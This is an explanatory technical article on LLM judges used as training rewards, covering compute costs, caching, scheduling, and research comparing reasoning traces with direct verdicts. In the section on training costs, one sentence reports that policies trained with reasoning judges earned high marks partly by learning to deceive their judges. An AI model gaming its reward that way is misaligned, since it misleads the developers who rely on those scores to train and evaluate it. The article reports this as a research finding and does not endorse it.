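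Beam's developers also tried two ways of getting finer rewards, and both did worse than plain verdicts. When the judge scored answers one at a time (pointwise), the scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. When the reward was the strength of the judge's preference, it became nearly maximal even for answers that differed slightly or not at all. Pointwise scoring takes less computation than comparing answers, but that would have been little benefit here if it trained a worse model.

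### What training runs have cost

Meta's study gives the clearest figures for a judge that reasons about every answer. Liu and colleagues trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with judges of similar size, which scored each answer from 0 to 9. They used four servers with eight A100s each to train the policy and another four to run the judge. The 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,840 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues say that a reasoning judge can use at least as much compute as the policy, since it has to grade everything the policy writes. They limited reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters because of the compute required, but went up to 14 billion for judges that gave scores without reasoning first.

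Training the judge took less compute than running it. Each training pass over the example judgments took about 10 hours on eight GPUs, and the reasoning judges needed two or three passes. Reinforcement learning then took 20 to 40 hours on 32 GPUs. The total was roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, well under half of what it took to run the judge for one policy. This total excludes the compute used to generate the example judgments with a larger model.

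When Liu and colleagues switched to comparing all pairs in groups of eight, training took about six times as long on the same hardware. This is consistent with the growth in judgments, which is 3.5-fold if each pair is judged in one order and sevenfold if it is judged in both. At that rate, a 1,200-step run would take a month, and they cited the compute required as their reason for not running larger pairwise experiments. Even with the extra compute, the policies trained with reasoning judges earned high marks partly by learning to deceive judges.

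Training time can grow faster than the number of judgments. In *Tournament-GRPO*, a policy learned to write research reports using web searches, and a 72-billion-parameter model judged them. Training took 11.5 hours when the judge scored reports individually and 88.6 hours when it compared all pairs, nearly eight times as long for 3.5 times as many judgments.

The study's own method compares answers in a knockout tournament. Eight answers need seven judgments: four in the first round, two in the second and one in the final. Yet training with one tournament per prompt took 59.7 hours, five times as long as scoring each answer individually, which needed eight judgments. Running four tournaments per prompt raised the total to 28 judgments but added only 13.4 hours.

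The number of judgments therefore does not explain most of the extra time. Part of it may be waiting, since a tournament cannot begin until there are answers to pair up, and each round depends on the previous one. But comparing all pairs involves no rounds and took even longer, so waiting cannot be the whole explanation. The times are also rough, because the one for individual scoring is an average over five versions of that method and the others come from single runs. Early in training, after 600 steps, policies trained with two and three tournaments per prompt scored 51.0 and 52.3 on a test of research reports, compared with 46.3 for all pairs and 42.4 for one tournament.

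### Reusing the prompt

Judges process the same text repeatedly, so a server can save work through prefix caching, which stores the results for text it has already processed. This works only when two prompts begin with exactly the same tokens, because the results for each token depend on everything before it. The instructions and the question should therefore come before the answers.

Caching helps most with repeated votes, since every vote on a comparison uses the same prompt. Five votes in the worked example need 12,500 tokens without caching and 6,500 with it. When the answers are swapped, the two prompts match only up to the first answer, so the second order can reuse only the 300 tokens of instructions and question.

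Caching also reduces the input to process when a judge compares all pairs in a group. Without caching, 28 comparisons of 1,500 input tokens each require processing 42,000 tokens. With caching, the server processes the instructions and question once, each of the seven answers that appear in first position once, and the second answer in every comparison. The total is 300 + 7 × 600 + 28 × 600 = 21,300 tokens, about half as many.

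Caching does not reduce the 28,000 tokens of reasoning, so it makes a trace more expensive relative to a direct verdict. If cached tokens are free, writing traces for all 28 comparisons multiplies the price by 7.6, compared with 4.3 without caching.

Wan and colleagues checked their judge's server logs to see whether caching worked as well in practice. Their judge examines an AI agent's work on a computer over several turns, and each turn adds to the same conversation. The server reused the entire previous prompt every time and processed only the new input. They therefore leave repeated input out of their cost estimates but include all generated tokens.

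### Judging while the policy writes

A training system can also hide some of the judge's time by starting on finished answers while the policy is still writing others. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains image generators with a reasoning judge, gives a formula for the saving. If the answers come in *K* batches, and each batch takes t_g seconds to generate and t_r seconds to judge, then overlapping the two saves

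(K − 1) × min(t_g, t_r).

If ten batches each take 15 seconds to generate and 25 to judge, running every step in turn takes 400 seconds. Generating the next batch while the judge scores the current one saves 135 of them. The saving can never exceed the total time spent on the faster stage, so a judge that is slower than the policy will still delay training.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) measures how much time a judge adds to training. At each step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the judge scored each answer separately, giving reasoning for all but the least important criteria. A step took 313 seconds with simple programmed rules and 563 seconds with the judge. Judging took 247 of those seconds, or about half a second per answer. Overlapping judging with other work reduced the step to 449 seconds, and switching to a faster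 judge reduced it to 337, 8% more than with the rules.

That 8% refers to elapsed time, not compute. The judge ran on 16 separate GPUs, as many as the policy used for training. Counting all 16 toward this run, each step used more than twice as much GPU time as with the rules, even with the faster judge. The true increase was probably smaller, because several runs shared the judge's GPUs.

Overlapping scoring with generation matters less when the policy's own answers are very long. Shopee's system scored each answer as soon as it was complete, which cut the time for the reward stage by about 85%. But CompassMax could write up to 32,000 tokens per answer, and generating them took most of each step, so overall training speed rose only from 1.16 to 1.17 times the original.

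When an agent operates a computer, the judge can start before the agent finishes its task. Wan and colleagues' judge summarises each step while the computer carries out the agent's next actions, when the agent's GPUs would otherwise be idle. This reduced the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

### How many GPUs to set aside

Developers often give the judge its own GPUs so that it does not take memory from the policy. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that runs on a separate cluster. But the right number of GPUs is hard to predict, because the judge's work comes in bursts. In *RollArt* (2025), developers training a policy to fix software set aside four of 32 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter judge, which used only 7.4% of those four GPUs' capacity on average. Meta's judge, by contrast, had half of all the GPUs.

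The difference shows how much the cost depends on the task. An agent may spend a long time on one piece of software before there is anything to judge. Meta's policies, by contrast, wrote at most 2,048 tokens per answer, and the judge could write up to 4,096 tokens about each answer.

*RollArt* recommends renting GPUs for the judge only when there is work for it. This is easier for a judge than for a policy because the judge's parameters do not change during training, so any available copy will do. *RLHFless* (2026) uses on-demand computing for the whole training process and avoids processing the same prompt more than once. On real hardware, it cut costs by up to 44.8%. That figure covers both the policy and the reward model, so the saving on a generative judge alone could be larger or smaller.

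## The case for reasoning before every verdict

A 1,000-token reasoning trace more than quadruples the cost of a typical small judge's verdict. The case for paying for one every time is that judging requires reasoning. A person deciding which of two proofs is right works through them line by line, which a judge that must answer immediately cannot do.

A language model produces a direct verdict in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on each other. If a proof fails at step 12 for a reason that appears only after working through steps 1 to 11, one pass may not be enough. A judge that reasons in writing first can record the result of each step and use it in later passes.

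A trace also gives the judge a chance to recall relevant facts. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a trace in which the judge compares two recipes for tahu gejrot, an Indonesian tofu dish. The judge first leaned towards recipe B because recipe A was unfinished. But A's sauce used kecap manis, a sweet soy sauce, while B's used ordinary soy sauce. The judge recalled that the dish typically calls for kecap manis and became less confident in B.

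A developer can also get better verdicts from a generative judge by using more compute, without new labels or retraining. The judge can write a longer trace or vote several times on the same answer. A scalar reward model returns the same number each time it scores an answer, so scoring it again adds nothing.

### Training a judge on its own reasoning

Mahan and colleagues carried out the founding experiment for this view in 2024, starting all their judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training it, they tested the model on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of 61,000 pairs on general instructions. It picked the labelled answer 52.3% of the time when it had to give a verdict directly and 67.8% of the time when it reasoned first. On RewardBench, reasoning raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 75.2%.

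They then trained the model in four ways. The simplest uses no traces. The judge receives the prompt *x*, which includes both answers, and learns to make the correct verdict token *v* more probable by minimising −log P(v | x).

The second, STaR-SFT, adapts a 2022 method called the Self-Taught Reasoner. The judge writes a trace and a verdict for each comparison, and the researchers discard judgments with the wrong verdict. Supervised fine-tuning on the rest minimises −log P(J | x) − log P(v | x, J), where *J* is the trace.

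The third is rationalisation, in which a model is given the label and explains why the preferred answer is better. The judge then learns to produce the same explanation and verdict without the label. The loss is the same as for STaR-SFT, and only the source of the traces differs.

The fourth, STaR-DPO, also uses the failures. It pairs a judgment that reached the correct verdict (J_w, v_w) with one that reached the wrong verdict (J_l, v_l) on the same comparison, and applies direct preference optimisation. Training maximises

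log σ( β · [ log P(J_w, v_w | x) / P_ref(J_w, v_w | x) − log P(J_l, v_l | x) / P_ref(J_l, v_l | x) ] ),

where P_ref comes from a frozen copy of the judge and β, which controls how strongly the difference counts, was 1. At the start the two copies are identical, so the value inside the logarithm is σ(0), or 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the correct judgment and halves that of the wrong one, it rises to σ(log 4), or 0.8.

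The three methods that use traces ran for three rounds, with each round using a new third of the data. Mahan and colleagues repeated the experiment with UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. The table gives accuracy after the last round, first with one vote and then with a majority vote of 32.

| Training data | Method | New pairs from the same collection | RewardBench |
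|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | STaR-SFT | 66.1 / 67.4 | 75.5 / 77.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Rationalisation | 71.2 / 73.2 | 67.6 / 69.5 |
| UltraFeedback | STaR-DPO | 72.1 / 73.6 | 79.2 / 82.6 |
| UltraInteract | STaR-SFT | 78.1 / 80.1 | 70.5 / 72.0 |
| UltraInteract | Rationalisation | 90.4 / 90.8 | 58.2 / 58.2 |
| UltraInteract | STaR-DPO | 85.6 / 90.2 | 74.4 / 79.2 |

Reasoning gave no advantage on familiar kinds of data. The scalar reward model and the judge trained to give direct verdicts both scored about 73 to 74% on new UltraFeedback pairs, the same as STaR-DPO. On new UltraInteract pairs they scored about 94%, ahead of every judge that reasoned.

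The advantage of reasoning before a verdict appeared on unfamiliar data. After training on UltraInteract, STaR-DPO scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The untrained model scored 76.6% when it reasoned first, the direct-verdict judge scored 70.8%, and the scalar model did worse than random guessing. After training on UltraFeedback, STaR-DPO scored 91.0% on the safety questions, compared with 81.8% for the best model that did not reason.

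### Why wrong traces helped and hindsight did not

STaR-SFT barely changed the judge's score on UltraFeedback, which was 67.8% before training and 67.4% after. This is probably because the filter keeps only traces the judge would have written anyway, on comparisons it already gets right. The filter removes the comparisons the judge gets wrong, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. A correct verdict is also weak evidence of good reasoning, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time.

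STaR-DPO learns from the contrast between a successful reasoning trace and a failed one. Both discuss the same two answers and may share a lot of text, such as a summary of the question, so making the successful trace more probable than the other mostly changes the parts that differ. In the earlier comparison about ocean animals, the useful difference would be the sentence that counts the animals.

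Mahan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and filtering can work. On UltraInteract, STaR-SFT raised accuracy from 68.8% to 80.1%, though STaR-DPO still did much better.

Rationalisation showed the opposite pattern. It matched STaR-DPO on new pairs from both collections but did badly on RewardBench and got worse with every round. With 32 votes, the judge trained on UltraFeedback fell from 75.8% to 71.9% and then 69.5%. The judge trained on UltraInteract ended at 58.2%, far below the untrained model.

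Mahan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the explanations a judge is trained on and its own way of writing. The judge can reproduce those explanations on familiar comparisons, but on new ones it writes differently, and it has had no practice turning that writing into a verdict. Their results give this some support. A judge trained only on GPT-4's traces scored 70.5% on RewardBench, while one trained on GPT-4's traces in the first round and its own in the next two scored 78.3%.

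A similar test with a larger Llama model fits less well. The judge scored 77.1% after one round of training on the larger model's traces, but its score fell to 63.4% after two more rounds, even though those rounds used its own traces.

Writing the reasoning in hindsight may itself be a problem. A writer who already knows that B is better only has to argue for B, and can leave out the step that would reveal which answer is better. A judge trained on such text practises defending verdicts more than reaching them. Voting results on new UltraInteract pairs are consistent with this. Using 32 votes added 4.6 points for STaR-DPO but only 0.4 for rationalisation, as one would expect if the rationalising judge nearly always picked the same answer in a given pair, whatever reasoning it wrote.

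In the main result, voting also produced nearly all of STaR-DPO's lead over the direct-verdict judge on RewardBench. With UltraFeedback training, the direct-verdict judge scored 78.9%, while STaR-DPO scored 82.6% with 32 traces per comparison and 79.2% with one. (Mahan and colleagues quote 81.9% in their text, which is the score after the second round.) After UltraInteract training, however, STaR-DPO led by 16 points on RewardBench's reasoning questions, and voting added only about 5 points on the benchmark as a whole. The reasoning itself probably accounts for much of that 16-point lead.

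### Rewarding correct verdicts

In 2025, several teams replaced these rounds of training with reinforcement learning. They mostly used group relative policy optimisation and rewarded each judgment whose verdict matched the preference label, so nobody had to write or grade a reasoning trace.

*Reward Reasoning Models* (2025) describes judges that learned this way without any example traces. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and Zhou (2026) also tried an offline version, in which a separately trained critic model gives the judge good and bad traces to learn from.

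The method needs reliable labels, which are scarce for everyday requests. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, therefore built comparisons in which the better answer was already known. They took 17,000 prompts from real chatbot users and had a language model write a distorted version of each, then answer that version. The result reads well but does not do what the original user asked, so it can serve as the worse answer. Another 5,000 comparisons paired a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

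The Meta team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these 22,000 comparisons. Its accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. An earlier Meta judge of the same size, trained on the same data through two rounds of direct preference optimisation, scored 70.2%. Continuous reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added a few points compared with training in separate rounds.

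Training raised their best judge, built on Qwen3-32B, from 66.5% to 76.8%. The best scalar model in the comparison scored 66.7% after training on ten times as many pairs. The judge's improvement over Qwen3-32B was smaller across five benchmarks, from 77.3% to 80.8%, and only 0.6 points on JudgeBench. Because Qwen3-32B already reasoned before its verdicts, these gains show the value of practice at judging, not how much worse the judge would do without reasoning first.

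Whitehouse and colleagues also used the reward to reduce position bias. In one version, a verdict earned a reward only if the judge was right with the two answers in either order. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, this raised the share of PPE Correctness pairs that it judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, and cut the share of reversed verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7%. A judge of the same size that scored each answer separately reached 53.8% correct. It learned from the same pairs and earned a reward whenever it gave the better answer the higher score.

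Reinforcement learning can work without example traces, but examples seem to make it steadier. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5%, and their full method raised it to 91.4%. They call reinforcement learning alone insufficient, yet it accounted for two-thirds of the gain. In a smaller model trained without examples, traces grew steadily longer and the reward dropped sharply near the end of training. With examples, traces got shorter and then longer, and the reward rose smoothly.

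Before reinforcement learning, the RM-R1 judge was trained on 8,700 traces in which stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to justify the labelled answer. This method, rationalisation, did badly in the experiment by Mahan and colleagues. Yet this stage alone raised the RM-R1 judge's RewardBench score by three points, to 89.0%. Traces written with the answer known can therefore still be useful for training. The RM-R1 judge was four times as large as Mahan and colleagues' judge, and its traces came from much stronger models and followed a fixed structure, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains the better result.

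### Letting the judge choose its criteria

A judge that reasons in writing can also write its own criteria for each question. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters that does this. It reads the question and all the answers, writes principles for judging them, criticises each answer against those principles, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, the judge received a reward of 1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

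The idea came from a small experiment on RewardBench's harder chat questions. GPT-4o's accuracy was about the same whether it wrote its own principles first (75.9%) or used none (76.1%), but rose to 77.8% when it used only principles that had previously led it to the labelled answer. Gemma-2-27B, the model behind DeepSeek-GRM, scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the selected ones. Part of the gain from selection may be due to leakage, since principles chosen using the labels can contain hints about the right answer. Still, the finished DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% across four test sets when it wrote principles and 67.5% when it didn't.

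Liu and colleagues also found that when they gave the model the correct answer while collecting example traces, it sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Removing the traces written without the answer hurt the judge's performance more than removing those written with it.

RM-R1 first classifies each question. If the question involves mathematics, code or several steps of inference, the judge solves it and checks both answers against its own solution. For any other question, it writes a rubric, weights each criterion, and explains the weights before comparing the answers.

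Chen and colleagues give an example using the query "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and answer B explains seven. A judge trained only by reinforcement learning chose A for its range and clear layout. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and chose B, the labelled answer. Its written reasoning partly faulted A for including vision loss, which it described as untypical. Vision loss is a recognised complication of the disease, so RM-R1 reached the labelled verdict partly through an error. Training that rewards only the verdict would still give this judgment full reward.

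Chen and colleagues also tested how much the traces contributed. They fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same set of about 9,000 comparisons, once with verdicts only and once with traces and verdicts. Across RewardBench, RM-Bench and a third benchmark, RMB, the model averaged 76.6% when trained on verdicts only and 79.2% when trained with traces. The gain was 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB.

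On the full training data the gap was wider, with 77.4% for the judge trained only on verdicts and 81.2% for RM-R1. But RM-R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning and the other judge was not, so the reasoning trace may not explain the whole gap.

### More votes or a longer trace

A developer with compute to spare can have the judge write several reasoning traces or one long one. DeepSeek-GRM writes several, with new principles each time, and the developer adds up the scores. After 32 judgments, an answer's total can range from 32 to 320, so ties become rare.

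With one judgment per comparison, sampled with some randomness, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9% across the four test sets. Eight judgments raised the average to 70.6%, and another 24 raised it only to 71.0%. Liu and colleagues also trained a more conventional generative judge from the same base model, on as much of the same data as its format allowed. The conventional judge gained just 0.6 points from eight judgments. They attribute the difference to their training method, which taught DeepSeek-GRM to look at the answers from more perspectives.

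Discarding the weak judgments improved the results further. A second model, called a meta reward model, estimates whether each judgment is correct, and only the half it rates higher are counted in the vote. This raised the average score to 72.0% with eight judgments and 72.8% with 32. The four judgments kept from eight did better than 32 unfiltered ones. The best version of this generative judge therefore relies on a scalar model, which gives a score without written reasoning.

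Liu and colleagues also compared voting with using a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one judgment from a 671-billion-parameter version. The smaller judge fits in much less memory, but its 32 votes take more than 20 times as much arithmetic if the traces are of similar length, because the larger model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

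Hong and colleagues argue that a judge should write one long reasoning trace before its verdict. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judge each training comparison ten times, and kept the longest trace that reached the correct verdict. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate about 6,000 of these traces, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they used the same data to train a scalar reward model and two judges that wrote short traces, one trained on explanations written by people and the other on QwQ-32B's summaries of its reasoning. The table gives their results on RM-Bench.

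| Judge | Accuracy | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.3 | None |
| Short trace, learned from people | 67.8 | 102 |
| The same, 16 votes | 68.1 | 1,535 |
| Short trace, learned from QwQ-32B | 67.5 | 401 |
| The same, 16 votes | 68.6 | 6,341 |
| Long trace, before reinforcement learning | 75.2 | 3,229 |
| Long trace, after reinforcement learning | 75.1 | 1,799 |

The long trace beat a vote among 16 short ones by 7 points when both used a similar number of tokens, and it beat votes that used more than three times as many tokens by 6.5 points. Voting can help only if a fair number of the traces find the error. If finding it takes a thousand tokens, 16 traces of a hundred tokens each will probably all miss it.

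Reinforcement learning shortened the long traces by 44% with almost no loss of accuracy, so a large part of their original length was unnecessary. But some of the length was useful. When Hong and colleagues trained a judge on the shortest correct traces instead of the longest, it wrote less and was less accurate on every benchmark.

The gain varied widely by subject. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, the long trace scored 72.3% and the scalar model 59.5%. On code, the scores were 54.7% and 53.9%. On a newer set of human preferences, the long trace led by only 1.4 points. The scalar model was also at a disadvantage because it learned from just 6,000 comparisons, and such models tend to need a lot of data.

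In RM-R1, Chen and colleagues trained five versions of a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits between 512 and 8,192 tokens, and average accuracy also rose with the limit. But other judges worked with shorter reasoning. The traces of J1's 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens during training.

DeepSeek's researchers found a case where long reasoning did not produce better judgments. On 300 comparisons from RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model known for its long traces, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge that had been through only the first, fine-tuning stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training. R1's skill at solving problems did not automatically make it a good judge of ordinary answers.

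### Breadth and depth

One explanation for such mixed results is that different comparisons need different kinds of reasoning. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes breadth, which means checking an answer against many criteria, from depth, which means working through the problem and judging the answers against the result.

Two comparisons illustrate the difference between broad and deep reasoning. In the first, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. One answer is detailed but in English, and the other is in Japanese. A judge that reasoned broadly included language among its criteria and chose the Japanese answer, while one that reasoned deeply concentrated on the history and chose the English one.

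The second comparison is about which of several chemical reactions is most likely to occur. The wrong answer picks one in which magnesium displaces potassium, although potassium is more reactive. The broad trace favored this answer for discussing every option, while the deep trace worked out the reaction first and reached the correct verdict.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on different traces. They made broad traces by merging the criteria from several ordinary ones, and deep traces by having a model solve the task before judging. A mixed version learned from broad traces for questions of preference and deep traces for questions of fact. The table shows accuracy on each kind of comparison after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

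| Training traces | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 / 68.9 | 72.2 / 76.4 |
| Broad | 69.3 / 71.0 | 70.2 / 71.5 |
| Deep | 65.9 / 71.0 | 72.8 / 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 / 72.6 | 73.5 / 78.7 |

Trace length does not explain these differences. The broad judge wrote the longest traces, averaging 824 tokens, but was the worst on correctness. The deep judge averaged 702 tokens, and the mixed judge, called Mix-GRM, averaged 731.

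Zhang and colleagues conclude that each kind of reasoning helps with one kind of task and harms the other. This fits the results after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, however, the deep judge matched the broad one on preference, while the broad judge was still about 5 points worse than the ordinary one on correctness. A developer who had to choose one kind of reasoning would therefore do better with deep reasoning.

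Mix-GRM also got better at choosing the form of reasoning that suited the task. It did so in 73% of its traces after fine-tuning and 95% after reinforcement learning, although the reward depended only on the verdict. These figures are approximate because the researchers identified the forms partly by counting criteria and looking for certain phrases. RM-R1 is prompted to sort questions in much the same way, whereas Mix-GRM learned to do it from examples and rewards.

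### The strongest results

Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with a well-known scalar model of the same size and with two large general-purpose models.

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 95.3 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 69.0 |
| Mix-GRM, 8B | 91.8 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 64.8 |
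| Skywork-Reward, 8B (scalar) | 93.9 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 61.7 |

At 8 billion parameters, the reasoning judge beats the scalar model by 10 points on RM-Bench, where a single wrong word can decide a comparison. It also leads on RMB and PPE, but trails by about 2 points on both versions of RewardBench. DeepSeek-GRM's results were also mixed, though its strengths were different. It beat a scalar model built on the same 27-billion-parameter base by 11 points on RMB, but lost to it by 7 points on PPE Correctness, which uses the kind of checkable questions on which reasoning ought to help.

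Larger judges that reason do much better. J1's best version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 93.6% on RewardBench and 90.3% on RM-Bench in 2025, close to the two general-purpose models in the table. It averaged 80.8% across five benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for o3, although o3 scored higher on JudgeBench. Gemini-3-Flash beats the scalar model by 21 points on RM-Bench, but it is also newer and more capable, and these scores do not measure how much of its lead would remain if it had to answer with a single letter.

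## The case for a direct verdict

One argument for leaving out the written reasoning is that many comparisons are easy. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two explanations of why Mars looks red, one correctly naming iron oxide and the other naming copper oxide. The paper's judge chose correctly with and without extended reasoning, since the choice requires only recalling a fact.

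Training can make more comparisons easy enough to judge without written reasoning. In Mahan and colleagues' experiment, a judge trained only on verdict tokens matched the judges that reasoned, at least on data similar to its training data.

The compute saved could also go toward a larger judge. A 13-billion-parameter judge could read the prompt and give a direct verdict with the same amount of arithmetic that a typical 8-billion-parameter judge needs to read it and write a 1,000-token trace. At commercial prices, the same money would buy a direct verdict from a judge of about 35 billion parameters, if the price per token rises in proportion to size. A developer could instead keep the small judge and use the savings to have the policy write more answers.

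A direct verdict can therefore be less accurate than a reasoned one and still be the better choice, if the compute it saves is more useful elsewhere.

### Scores without a trace

Some of the best evidence for leaving out the reasoning trace comes from judges that score answers. Wang and colleagues measured how much a brief explanation narrows a judge's distribution of scores from 1 to 9. On RewardBench, an explanation reduced the standard deviation of the score distribution from about 0.8 points to 0.3 for GPT-4o and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

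A narrower score distribution can lose useful information about uncertainty. Suppose an answer may contain a serious error, and a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 4. The mean is 5.8. If the judge first writes a trace that overlooks the error, nearly all the probability moves to 7, and the answer scores about the same as one that clearly deserves a 7.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when each judge scored answers one at a time, first with an explanation and then without.

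| Judge | Using the most probable score | Using the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 / 84.0 | 87.4 / 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 / 72.2 | 72.7 / 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 / 62.7 | 63.8 / 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 / 66.0 | 64.6 / 75.2 |

Removing the explanation added an average of 6.5 points with the mean score, but only 1.4 with the most probable score. The smaller judges gained the most. Wang and colleagues also tried prompts in which the judge scored both answers together. Across all the scoring prompts, removing the explanation improved results in 30 of the 40 cases that used the mean.

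The judges wrote only one short explanation per judgment, choosing the most probable token at each step. Averaging over many explanations would restore some of the lost spread. The experiment therefore supports using a direct score over a single short explanation, but it does not compare a direct score with a vote among many explanations.

The results were very different when the judges had to name the better answer instead of scoring. GPT-4o still did slightly better on RewardBench without an explanation, at 90.5% compared with 88.6%. But Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, Mistral's from 63.9% to 59.1%, and Prometheus's from 69.7% to 48.8%. On a second benchmark, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, much worse than guessing. Its developers had trained it to write feedback before judging, which may be why it did so badly without writing any.

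Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers in one prompt takes a more capable judge, so a small model gains more from written reasoning than it loses from the reduced spread in its judgments. Most generative judges compare answers in pairs, so removing the reasoning helps only some of them.

### More answers instead of more checking

A developer who wants correct answers to mathematics problems can use compute to check solutions or to generate more of them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two approaches using the same amount of compute. In one method, a model writes several solutions, a generative judge checks each one several times in writing, and the method selects the solution with the best average verdict. The other method, self-consistency, has the model write many solutions and picks the most common final answer without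 using a judge.

If the model writes *S* solutions and the judge checks each one *V* times, the cost is proportional to

S × (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The trained judges in these experiments could write checks twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. Checking a solution 32 times then costs 64 times as much as writing it. For the price of two solutions with 32 checks each, the model could write 130 solutions without any checks.

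Earlier comparisons made checking look efficient because they counted only the solutions. A trained Llama-3.1-8B judge needed a quarter as many solutions as self-consistency to reach the same accuracy. But when Singhi and colleagues also counted the compute used for the checks, the judge needed eight times as much compute as self-consistency. The table gives the compute checking needed to match self-consistency and to beat its best result by the amount shown.

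| Model and test | To match | Later gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |

MATH and AIME are sets of competition math problems, and AIME is the harder set. The gains on MATH take a lot of compute and are small in absolute terms. Singhi and colleagues used 128 MATH problems, so a gain of 3.8% means at most about five more problems solved.

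Checking is worth more on hard problems because self-consistency, which picks the most common answer, fails when the right answer is rare. If only three of a hundred solutions are correct, generating another hundred will not make the correct answer the most common, but a good judge may pick it out. Checking improved on self-consistency by up to 30% in relative terms on the hardest level of MATH. However, an untrained judge needed up to 16 times as much compute as a trained one to reach the same accuracy.

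Even a developer with a large budget should spend more of any increase on solutions than on checks. In the Llama experiments on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as the budget raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the budget raised to the power 0.39. A budget 100 times as large should therefore go toward about 14 times as many solutions, with about six times as many checks per solution.

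These results support putting compute into generating answers ahead of judging them, but only where a program can count matching answers. Two good replies to a request for career advice will never be identical, so self-consistency can't choose between them. A developer still needs a judge for such replies, and has to work out how little compute it can use.

### One pass over each answer

A verifier that reads each solution once and returns a number uses much less compute than one that writes out its checks. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) built such a verifier from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It is a scalar reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, not a generative judge, but a generative judge that gives a direct verdict uses about as much compute as a scalar model of the same size on the same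 input.

A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The table compares the accuracy of different ways of choosing among them on the 2025 AIME problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Method of choosing | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Commonest answer | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Highest-scoring solution | 60.8 | 63.9 |
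| Highest total score | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Highest mean score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1 | 65.6 |

Choosing the highest-scoring solution did worse than self-consistency on AIME. With more solutions, the verifier is more likely to give a wrong one a very high score. Adding up the scores for each final answer protects against this. If ten solutions reach an answer of 12 and score 0.5 each, their total of 5 beats a single solution that reaches 15 and scores 0.95. But the scores can still overturn a narrow majority. If three solutions share an answer and score 0.3 each, while two others share a different answer and score 0.8 each, the totals are 0.9 and 1.6, so the minority answer wins.

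The last method in the table takes the average score of the solutions with the same final answer and subtracts

0.5 × ln(N) / (n + 1),

where *N* is the total number of solutions and *n* is the number with that answer. With 32 solutions, the penalty is about 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.16 for one that appears ten times.

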